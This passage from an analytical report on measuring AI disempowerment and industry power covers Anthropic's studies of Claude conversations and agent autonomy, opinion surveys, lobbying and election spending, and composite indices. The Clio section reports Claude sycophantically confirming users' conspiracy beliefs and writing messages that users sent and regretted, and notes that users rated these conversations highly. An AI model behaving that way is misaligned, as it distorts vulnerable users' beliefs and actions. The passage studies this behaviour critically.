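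Anthropic did not give in, so the Pentagon's power over this one company looks small by Dahl's measure, however much business it lost. The effect on other suppliers could be much larger. To measure it, a researcher could count how many of the Pentagon's AI contracts limited the system's use before February 2026 and how many do so now. Most of these contracts are not public, so the count would probably have to come from a congressional committee or a government auditor.

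## Usage logs and surveys of AI users

Anthropic can analyze what millions of ordinary users ask Claude, though it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. An AI company's logs hold the text of each conversation, the time between messages and any rating the user gives. For AI agents, models that can take actions such as running code, the logs may also show each action and whether a person approved it. Outsiders see almost none of this. If a caseworker asks a chatbot whether an applicant is lying and then refuses the claim, the agency's files will contain the refusal, but only the caseworker and the chatbot's developer will have the conversation.

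### Studying chats that nobody reads

Having staff read a million private conversations would be slow and a serious breach of privacy, so Anthropic built Clio, a tool that gives the job to language models. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The analysis had four stages:

1. A small, cheap model discards conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. It also discards those in which the user has malicious aims.
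2. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, compares each remaining conversation with written definitions and rates it "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe".
3. The same model writes a short description of what the user and the AI did.
4. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarizes each group without identifying anyone.

Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones on a test set, and more than 95 percent were within one level. That still leaves room for large errors in the rarest category. About 1 conversation in 245 had a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs. If the model wrongly rated a tenth of those as severe, they would make up more than half of all the severe cases it found, and the 95 percent figure would not reveal the error. The first stage could also cause undercounting, because it misses about a tenth of the conversations it should keep.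 Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

The study calls a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the site is degraded scrubland. It might press them into putting economic needs first when they care more about nature. Or it might write a public comment in their name that does not express what they think.

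This definition is much narrower than power in Dahl's sense. An applicant who understands why the welfare agency refused her and writes exactly what she means in her appeal is not disempowered, even if the agency throws the appeal away. Losing a skill doesn't necessarily count as disempowerment either, as when someone can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or what the user did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower someone. They compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The potential for disempowerment exists even if the doctor behaves perfectly. Separately, they looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.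 The table combines their results with figures from Anthropic's summary of the study:

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The last column covers conversations with either moderate or severe potential, so it is not a subset of the severe ones.

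In the severe cases, Claude typically agreed too much with the user rather than inventing falsehoods. Some users described an elaborate conspiracy against them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Others asked what to text a partner, received a complete script, and appeared to send it word for word. Some of them later returned and said "it wasn't me". People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them.

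The signs of actual harm probably understate how often it occurs, because a user who regrets a message the next day may never tell Claude, or may do so in a new conversation that the analysis treats separately. The estimates of potential harm could be too high or too low, because the model has to judge whether a user's beliefs are accurate without being able to check the facts. For example, a Dutch parent who correctly said in 2015 that the tax authority was persecuting thousands of innocent families would have sounded paranoid.

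Rates per conversation also don't show how many people are affected. If each user has 300 conversations a year, and the severe risk to beliefs occurs in 1 in 1,300 of them at random, about a fifth of users will encounter it within a year. If the same few people account for most of the cases, far fewer users will encounter it, but those few may be seriously harmed. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

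### Relationships, and who is at risk

About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind. (This figure is not comparable with the 0.076 percent, which counts only severe risk to beliefs.) The rate was about 5 percent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 percent for software development, which came up in about 40 percent of all conversations. An average over all of Claude's traffic would therefore fall whenever programmers used it more, even if the rate for conversations about relationships stayed the same.

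Logs can show a user's distress, though they don't record income or ethnicity. Roughly 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The potential for disempowerment rose with the user's vulnerability, and also when users treated Claude as an authority, became attached to it or depended on it for daily life. So the people most at risk include many who are least able to judge the advice they get.

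### Why the rate rose, and why users liked it

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked further back using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In this sample, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, though their share stayed below 10 percent.

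The rise began shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but continued for several months, so the new models probably don't fully explain it. Personal topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

Better models could by themselves raise the share of ratings that concern risky conversations. Suppose users leave 1,000 ratings, including 400 about plain failures such as broken code and 40, or 4 percent, about risky conversations. If better models halve the failures, 800 ratings remain, and the same 40 make up 5 percent. Sharma and colleagues could not separate this effect from other causes of a rise.

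For all three kinds of distortion, users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted someone else's, but stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs. A company that trained its chatbot to seek high ratings, much as the adviser in Oberman's model seeks approval, might therefore reward some of the most harmful conversations.

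Companies often train a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer, instead of training directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and had one of Anthropic's preference models choose among them. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. On this test, the preference model did not push Claude toward disempowering people, but it did little to prevent it.

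### When users stop approving every step

Conversations like these mostly end in advice, but agents can act, so their logs are closer to a record of who is in charge. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, examines Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, and the actions of agents that customers build on Anthropic's models. A turn in Claude Code starts when the user gives an instruction and ends when Claude stops working.

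Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of Claude's turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were choosing to give Claude longer tasks. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

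One interpretation is that users gradually lose control, because they stop checking individual actions and their extra interruptions fall far short of making up for it. The Decoder reports the findings similarly, under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Anthropic prefers the view that users learn to delegate. An expert who watches the work and stops it at the right moment has far more control than a beginner who clicks "approve" 40 times without understanding the code. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with users delegating well, although Claude itself classified which tasks had succeeded.

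The data fit both readings because they record when people stepped in, but not whether they should have. People most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32 percent share also holds for experienced users, they correct or inform Claude in about 3 turns out of 100. Whether that is enough depends on how many turns go wrong.

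Experience may not be the cause either. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have favored automatic approval from the start.

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic considers this a useful form of oversight. That seems right but incomplete, because in 35 percent of these stops Claude was offering the user a choice between approaches. The user makes the decision, but Claude influences it by choosing the options, just as someone who sets a board's agenda influences what the board decides.

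People appeared to be involved in 87 percent of the actions that customer-built agents took on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes misclassified actions as having human involvement. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where tests can catch many mistakes before they matter, but a welfare agency can't check its decisions to refuse benefits this way.

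### The trouble with counting use

Anthropic has since reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which could be read as a sign of gradual disempowerment or of commercial success. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, objects that many proposed measures fail to distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. Even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense.

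The objection is correct, and it applies to turn length and automatic approval as much as to hours of use. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. Two programmers might both spend 20 hours a week with Claude Code and approve everything automatically. In an interview, one can explain why the program is built as it is and what would break if somebody removed last week's changes, while the other has no idea. Their logs could look the same, but the second programmer can no longer fix the program without the agent.

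The post also proposes a person's ability to predict what a system will do as a sign of control. This would be easy to test at the welfare agency by giving caseworkers ten files and asking what the software will recommend for each. Prediction is not enough for control, since a prisoner can predict the guard's rounds. But a caseworker who cannot predict the software will struggle to notice when it goes wrong.

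The post also recommends planting errors to catch human overseers who rubber-stamp an AI's decisions. A reader's comment points out that this mainly tests for mistakes somebody thought of in advance. The test also misses failures caused by an institution's incentives, such as when staff notice a problem but keep quiet for fear of liability. The post counts people as more disempowered if they say they are, and several surveys have asked people about this.

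### How much control people feel they have

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, recruits its survey panel by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly every adult in the country has a chance of being selected. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports the center's general question about control. Pew Research Center (2026) asked people "how much of a say" they thought they had in their healthcare providers' use of AI.

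| What the question covers | Sample | A great deal or quite a bit | Some | Not too much or none | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control in whether AI is used in their lives | 5,023 US adults, June 2025 | 13% | 30% | 57% | – |
| Say over whether a provider uses AI in their healthcare | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | 17% | 16% | 53% | 14% |

The questions behind the 57 and 53 percent figures cover different things, and the healthcare question let people answer "not sure", so the fall doesn't show that people gained control. The answers on wanting more control are more alike. In 2025, 61 percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55 percent a year earlier. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that 63 percent want more say over its use in healthcare.

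Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (2025) found that few AI experts felt they had much control either, so ignorance of AI does not seem to explain the low figures. But many people are judging their control over AI without knowing whether it is being used. Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* reports that 46 percent of respondents were unsure whether AI had been used in their care.

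Differences between groups are hard to interpret for the same reason. White adults were more likely to report little or no say over AI in their healthcare (60 percent) than Black (43 percent), Asian (42 percent) or Hispanic adults (40 percent). White patients may expect more say, in which case felt control measures the gap between how much say people have and how much they think they are owed. The difference therefore doesn't establish that hospitals give white patients less say.

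Other polls are about control by humanity as a whole. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control. Someone could want that and still be happy with the AI in their own life, or the reverse.

### Where feelings and logs disagree

Logs and surveys mostly cover different people. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 51 percent said they did not use AI chatbots. These people do not appear in chat logs, although AI software may still assess their benefit claims or read their scans. Even if a welfare agency's software ran on Claude, Anthropic's logs would contain only a file about an applicant that someone else had submitted.

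Asking chatbot users how much control they feel they have can miss the losses that Sharma and colleagues looked for. In the same Pew survey, 58 percent of chatbot users said chatbots helped keep them informed, and 10 percent said chatbots hurt. Most of the 58 percent are probably right, but a person whose beliefs a chatbot has distorted will usually feel well informed too, as the high ratings for those conversations suggest. Feelings are a better guide to distorted actions, because people often notice afterwards that a message they sent didn't sound like them.

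Usage logs also fail to capture the powerlessness of a patient who didn't want AI in the consulting room and was never asked. Researchers could learn more by recruiting people who agree to share their chat histories and answer the same questions every few months. If someone came to rely more on AI but felt just as much in control, an interviewer could find out whether they had delegated well or failed to notice a loss of control. Sharma and colleagues call for interviews, studies that follow users across conversations, and randomized trials.

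### The company chooses what to count

Anthropic says that its data on agents exists "because we chose to build the infrastructure to collect it", and the company could also choose to stop collecting it. Anthropic decides which behavior to define as a problem, how long to keep the data and which results to publish, and it uses its own model for the grading.

Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting that users prefer its riskier conversations and that such conversations are becoming more common, since a firm that cared only about its image would probably not have published either finding. Two of the four people who wrote the disempowerment study also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they had reason to look for bad news. But outsiders cannot know which analyses were left unpublished, and Pew found that 59 percent of Americans have little or no confidence in US companies to develop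 and use AI responsibly.

Claude also has relatively few users, with 6 percent of American adults using it in February 2026, compared with 44 percent for ChatGPT. A fifth of chatbot users sought emotional support or advice, which is close to the topics where Sharma and colleagues found the highest risk. Most of those conversations were presumably with other companies' models. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and definitions so that other developers can run the same analysis. Because different chatbots attract different users, the results would not show which one was safer, but each company's trend would be informative.

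Customers can provide some usage data without going through the AI developer. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines activity records from Claude Code with data on programmers' output. But this dataset is also private, so a company still decides what outsiders see.

An independent auditor could do better without anyone publishing conversations. The auditor would draw a random sample inside each large AI company, run the same published prompts on it, check some of the ratings by hand with users' permission, and release the rates every year. But a random sample would be nearly useless for detecting extreme power concentration, because a few people using a model to plan a seizure of power would generate a tiny share of its traffic. Anthropic's analysis of agents automatically leaves out any kind of task that only a small number of customers perform, which protects privacy but would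 also hide such people. An auditor looking for them would need access to the rare cases, including what the company's own staff and executives ask its strongest models to do.

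## Records of political spending and influence

Outsiders cannot read an AI company's logs, but a company must disclose some of its dealings with politicians when it tries to change the law. These records can cover effort, access or effect. Effort is what a company puts in, mainly lobbying fees and campaign money. Access is contact with the people who decide, through meetings, advisory seats or staff who move between the company and the government. Effect is a change in policy that would not otherwise have happened.

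Suppose a bill would force the welfare agency to publish its override rate. The vendor spends $200,000 on lobbyists, who get three meetings with the minister, and the final law omits the requirement. The spending measures the vendor's effort, and the meetings measure its access. The lobbying might have caused the omission, but the minister may have disliked the requirement from the start.

### What companies must disclose

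Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company with its own lobbyists files a quarterly report of its total lobbying spending, the bills and subjects its lobbyists worked on, and the chambers of Congress or agencies they contacted. The company does not have to name the officials they met. People count as lobbyists under the act only if they contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying, so a chief executive who has dinner with the president twice a year doesn't count. The totals also leave out most advertising, grants to think tanks, and gifts such as the seven-figure checks that tech companies wrote for President Trump's inauguration, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026).

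Each lobbying report gives one total for all subjects, so outsiders can't tell how much went to AI. Nearly all of Anthropic's spending presumably did, but Meta also lobbies on privacy, child safety and taxes. An analyst could estimate AI spending from the share of entries that mention AI, but this is very crude. If a company spends $6 million and mentions AI in 6 of 30 entries, the method assigns $1.2 million to AI, even if the lobbyists spent half their time on a single AI bill. The research group OpenSecrets instead counts the organizations that lobbied on AI, which gives a hospital chain that mentioned AI once the same weight as OpenAI. It found 648 in 2024, up from 458 in 2023.

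The EU's Transparency Register has weaker data on money but better data on access. Companies report their annual lobbying costs only as a range. But senior European Commission officials have to publish their meetings with lobbyists, including the subject, so a researcher can pick out the ones about AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of business lobbying, found 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. The rules are much looser for the member states' ministers and diplomats, who write EU laws together with Parliament.

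### Lobbying totals in 2026

Several trackers and news outlets have added up the American filings for 2026. The half-year figures below come from a Financial Times report summarized in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The others come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

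| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Google | January–June | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January–June | about $5 million |
| Anthropic | January–June | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | January–June | $2.22 million |
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July–September | about $7.5 million |

Spending is growing fastest among the AI developers. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending in the first half of the year and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. But Meta spent slightly more in one quarter than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first two quarters.

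The trackers do not fully agree. POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives $3.17 million for OpenAI and Anthropic together and puts Nvidia below Anthropic. Both can be right only if OpenAI spent almost nothing that quarter, which is unlikely given its half-year total. One possible cause is double counting, because a company's own report already includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms also file reports.

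Lobbying can also rise because a company is in a weak position. Anthropic spent a record amount on lobbying in the half-year when the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which gave it good reason to hire lobbyists. Treating that spending as a measure of influence would suggest that Anthropic was gaining power over the government during one of their worst disputes.

### Two networks in the midterms

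Campaign money from the AI industry dwarfs these lobbying budgets. AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. (Campaigns' spending on ads made with AI tools is a different matter. It measures how campaigns use the technology, and a candidate who wants strict AI laws may run such ads too.)

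Most of the money came from two rival networks:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Large donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic ($20 million to the network's nonprofit) |
| Spending on the Bores race in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
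| Early primary results | 25 of 28 candidates won, 1 lost, 2 had yet to face voters | Every candidate won except Bores, in 11 races |

The radio station WYSU (2026) reported the donation from Anthropic, and an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office gives the primary results. The industry side had far more money. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised over $140 million by April.

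Both networks did well in the primaries, but their results are weak evidence of influence. Molly White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that a super PAC can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. Dahl's senator who votes with the likely winner would look influential for the same reason. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 percent, but its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future put most of its roughly $10 million of general election spending into safe seats.

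The most it spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts AI and crypto groups together and finds that they lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, having spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones.

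The most expensive fight over AI policy came in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, lost even though his supporters in the AI safety camp spent about twice as much as Leading the Future spent against him. (Fortune (2026) puts his supporters' spending at $19 million, apparently because it counts groups besides Public First.) Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. He told both AI camps that he would not take his cues from either of them.

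A super PAC may care less about one seat than about frightening the other 534 members of Congress. White thinks much of the crypto groups' leverage comes from this fear, which could influence members without any further spending and would not appear in campaign finance records. Public First's leader, Brad Carson, made a similar argument for the other side in remarks quoted by the advocacy group Encode AI. He called Bores's loss a tactical defeat but a strategic victory, saying that pressure from Public First had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. That is possible, but the White House was also becoming more interested in regulating advanced models at the time, which gave OpenAI another reason to do so.

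### Forty losses in 41 votes

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and all but one went against the industry. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of them in Ohio, where several towns approved outright bans. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, whose voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77 percent of voters across all the measures opposed data center development.

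Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the Leading the Future network, said it had $50 million for campaigns in favor of data centers, starting in three battleground states, according to *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026). It spent at least $2.54 million on television ads in Ohio alone, according to *Pro-AI Data Center Group Spending At Least $2.54M on TV Ads* (Donnelly and Takver, 2026). Much of the opposition to data centers was local and cost little. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) had found 38 measures by September, 31 of which were put on the ballot by citizens' petitions.

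So a large budget did not buy the result, but the votes do not prove that the money had no effect, because nobody knows how people would have voted without the ads. If the ads had persuaded 10 percent of all voters, opposition would have been 87 percent without them, and the industry would have lost either way. The ads also faced paid opposition. Tech Oversight, a critic of large technology companies, found 136 federal and state races with ads about holding the industry to account, and cites estimates of $60 million in spending on those ads. Only two such ads had run between 2020 and 2024.

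Winning a vote does not always bring control. Nine of Byrne's 38 measures were only advisory, and state lawmakers can often overrule local zoning. To learn who gained control over data centers, a researcher should check in two years how many of the towns that voted against them have one.

### Issues few voters follow

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way when voters pay little attention. He compared rules on corporate takeovers in several countries and found that managers generally won while the subject stayed technical and obscure. Once an issue becomes prominent, politicians have more to lose by siding with business. On this view, the data center votes are a poor test of the industry's influence because data centers had become one of the best-known issues in American politics.

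Texas exempted data centers from sales tax, at a projected cost approaching $3.3 billion, according to an estimate cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). James Talarico, a winning Senate candidate, called for the exemption's repeal only after voters became angry about data centers. At the federal level, Tech Oversight notes that the 2025 budget included tax breaks for research and development that the industry had spent years lobbying for. This is weaker evidence of the industry's influence than it looks, since drug companies and manufacturers wanted the same tax breaks.

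AI groups sometimes seem to prefer not to draw attention to their industry in election campaigns. Fortune (2026) reported in March that television ads and fliers funded by AI and crypto groups in Illinois primaries mentioned those industries only occasionally and instead featured promises to oppose Trump. A voter could therefore help elect an opponent of AI regulation without learning that AI was an issue in the race.

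A researcher could test Culpepper's argument by comparing how often companies get their way on well-known and obscure issues, using the number of news stories as a rough measure of attention. If AI companies got their way on 3 of 10 well-known issues and 7 of 10 obscure ones, that would fit the argument. But some issues are obscure because hardly anyone objects to what the companies want, so the researcher would also need to find obscure issues on which someone clearly loses.

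### Seventeen experts on regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves an industry instead of the public. Kevin Wei and colleagues made an early attempt to identify how this might happen with AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly about too little regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favors some policy goals over others. The experts most often raised these channels of influence:

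| Channel | Experts who raised it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions get attention |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby and argue for their positions |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and other ties influence research |
| Information management | 9 | Companies control what officials learn |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to prestigious people in the industry |
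| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence news coverage |

These numbers show which channels the 17 experts had in mind, not how often each one works, and in a group that small the difference between 15 and 13 means little. The list is still a good guide to what official records miss. Lobbying reports cover part of the advocacy row and almost nothing in the others. The experts most often named agenda-setting, the form of power that Bachrach and Baratz accused researchers of overlooking.

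Later work has mostly added detail on effort and access. The interviews took place before Leading the Future existed, so the race-by-race tallies of its spending are new evidence. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl described how the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was written. Nearly a thousand participants could comment on drafts, but the companies that make the models also got their own workshops with the people writing the code. This documents unequal access, but not what the companies gained from it.

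### Money for research

Companies also pay for much of the research that officials rely on. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla (2021), looked at computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those with traceable funding had received money from large technology companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) found that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Many university researchers also need companies' models and chips to do their work.

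Research that depends on company money isn't necessarily biased. Anthropic's researchers, for example, reported that users liked some of its chatbot's most harmful conversations. The money may influence researchers' choice of questions more than their findings. A scholar with free access to a company's model can easily study how to make it more accurate, but will find it harder to study what the company tells legislators.

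A researcher could test for bias by following scholars before and after they receive company money. Suppose 30 percent of a group's papers criticize AI companies before the grants and 20 percent do afterwards, while the share among similar scholars without grants stays at 30 percent. The 10-point gap would suggest that the money reduced criticism, unless the companies picked scholars who were already changing their minds. The test also requires knowing who received what, and disclosure of free computing time is patchy.

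### Testing for an effect

The best causal evidence concerns access. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Each request described the group's attendees, at random, as either local constituents or campaign donors. Members of Congress and other senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012) found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator fell by 24 percent when that senator left office, which suggests that clients pay for connections as well as knowledge.

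Showing that access changes policy is much harder. One method is to compare what a company proposed with the final legal text. In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials in a document that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. The reporter Billy Perrigo obtained the document and wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that Parliament's version of the AI Act omitted earlier wording that suggested treating all general-purpose systems as high-risk. OpenAI had asked for this change, but so had Google and Microsoft, and some lawmakers may have agreed with them on the merits.

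The comparison is more informative with many proposals from opposing sides. Suppose the vendor of the welfare agency's software proposes 40 amendments to a bill and lawmakers adopt 18, while disability groups propose 40 and lawmakers adopt 6. The vendor seems to have three times the influence. But, like Dahl's chameleon, it may have asked only for changes its lobbyists expected to pass. It may also have persuaded the ministry to leave out a strict rule before anyone wrote a draft. That would be its greatest success, but no comparison of texts would show it.

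Another method compares policy with what different groups wanted. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 American policy questions this way and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence, while affluent people and business groups had a good deal. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 percent of the questions, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time. This method also doesn't prove causation, because companies and lawmakers may want the same thing for different reasons.

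Inaction also makes the AI industry's influence hard to measure. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, and most bills of any kind never become law, so a company that opposes regulation will usually get the outcome it wants even if it does nothing. A poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new data centers. If the legislature does not pass one, the industry may have blocked it, or legislators may have been slow. AI companies also disagree with one another, so the industry often has no single position.

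Combining the methods would give a stronger case. A researcher could look for a lawmaker who changed position soon after a meeting, adopted wording that only one company had proposed, and faced no obvious pressure from elsewhere. Emails released under freedom of information laws could confirm the order of events, but the evidence would still cover only one clause of one law.

### When lawmakers need the companies

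Contact between companies and lawmakers can also improve laws. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff (2006) argued that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research and drafting that small staffs cannot manage. AI companies know things about their systems that nobody else knows, including how unreleased models behave. A legislator who refused to meet them might write a safety rule that is impossible to follow or easy to avoid. Text copied from a company's proposal could therefore make a law better.

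This is a good argument for access, but not for exclusive access. Aghion and Tirole's model applies to legislators as well as caseworkers, since someone who understands too little to judge a recommendation will usually accept it. The company then has real authority over the technical parts of the law. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding it independently of the industry. One could measure progress by taking the technical claims companies make in hearings on a bill and counting how many the legislature's own staff were able to check.

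Spending records would be least useful if a company no longer had to persuade anyone. A government that could not collect taxes or defend itself without one supplier's AI systems might give that supplier what it wanted without being asked. The supplier could then stop lobbying, and its reported spending would fall to zero.

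## Composite indices built from many indicators

A composite index combines several indicators into one score. A single indicator can be ambiguous, since a company whose reported lobbying falls to zero may have lost interest in politics or may no longer need to persuade anyone. A second indicator, such as the number of government departments that could work for a month without the company's AI systems, would help distinguish these explanations. The United Nations has published a composite index of human development since 1990, and researchers have now proposed similar indices for AI.

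### From a concept to a score

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps for building a composite index. A researcher could follow them to rank welfare agencies by how much control their applicants have lost.

The researcher first has to define the concept and decide what belongs in it. For an index of performance, the OECD advises against mixing inputs, such as the number of AI systems an agency buys, with results, such as the share of wrongly refused applicants who get the decision reversed. The researcher then chooses the data. If no agency records how often its caseworkers use the software, the researcher might instead count those with access to it, which is only a rough substitute. Large agencies also receive more appeals than small ones, so appeal counts have to be divided by the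 number of refusals.

Some agencies will publish no figures, and the gaps probably won't be random. An agency that loses most of its appeals has a reason not to publish its reversal rate. If the researcher fills the gap with the average of the agencies that do publish, that agency gets an average score despite its poor record.

Days, percentages and dollars then need a common scale. A popular method sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 100:

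score = 100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose five agencies take 30, 60, 90, 120 and 400 days to pay people who win an appeal. On a scale where the fastest agency scores 0 and the slowest scores 100, the agency that takes 120 days scores 100 × 90/370, or 24. If the slowest agency closes, the 120-day agency's score rises to 100, although its applicants wait no longer than before.

After scaling the indicators, the developers of an index assign each one a weight. Experts can set the weights by dividing 100 points among the indicators, which the OECD considers workable for up to about a dozen. Most composite indices use equal weights, but equal weighting is also a value judgment. An equally weighted index with three indicators of chip ownership and one of appeals gives chip ownership three quarters of the total weight.

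A sensitivity test repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices of indicators, scales and weights. An agency's rank is meaningful if it stays between 3rd and 5th every time, but if it varies from 3rd to 17th, the researcher's choices have largely determined the result. The OECD's remaining steps include checking which indicators move together, breaking the score into its parts and comparing it with other measures.

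### When the weights decide the answer

This example uses made-up numbers. Its index of a country's AI power disparities has only two parts, and a higher score on either is worse.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of resources | 60 | 75 |
| Barriers to appeal | 40 | 30 |
| Total with weights of 50% and 50% | 50 | 52.5 |
| Total with weights of 30% and 70% | 46 | 43.5 |

The index shows the country getting worse with equal weights, but improving if barriers to appeal count for 70 percent. Concentration rose by 15 points and barriers fell by 10, so the total rises if concentration has a weight above 40 percent and falls if it has less. The data provide no basis for giving concentration a weight of 50 percent rather than 30.

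The choice of scale can also determine whether the index shows an improvement. If the researcher had measured concentration on a scale twice as wide, it would have risen by 7.5 points instead of 15, and an equally weighted index would show a small improvement.

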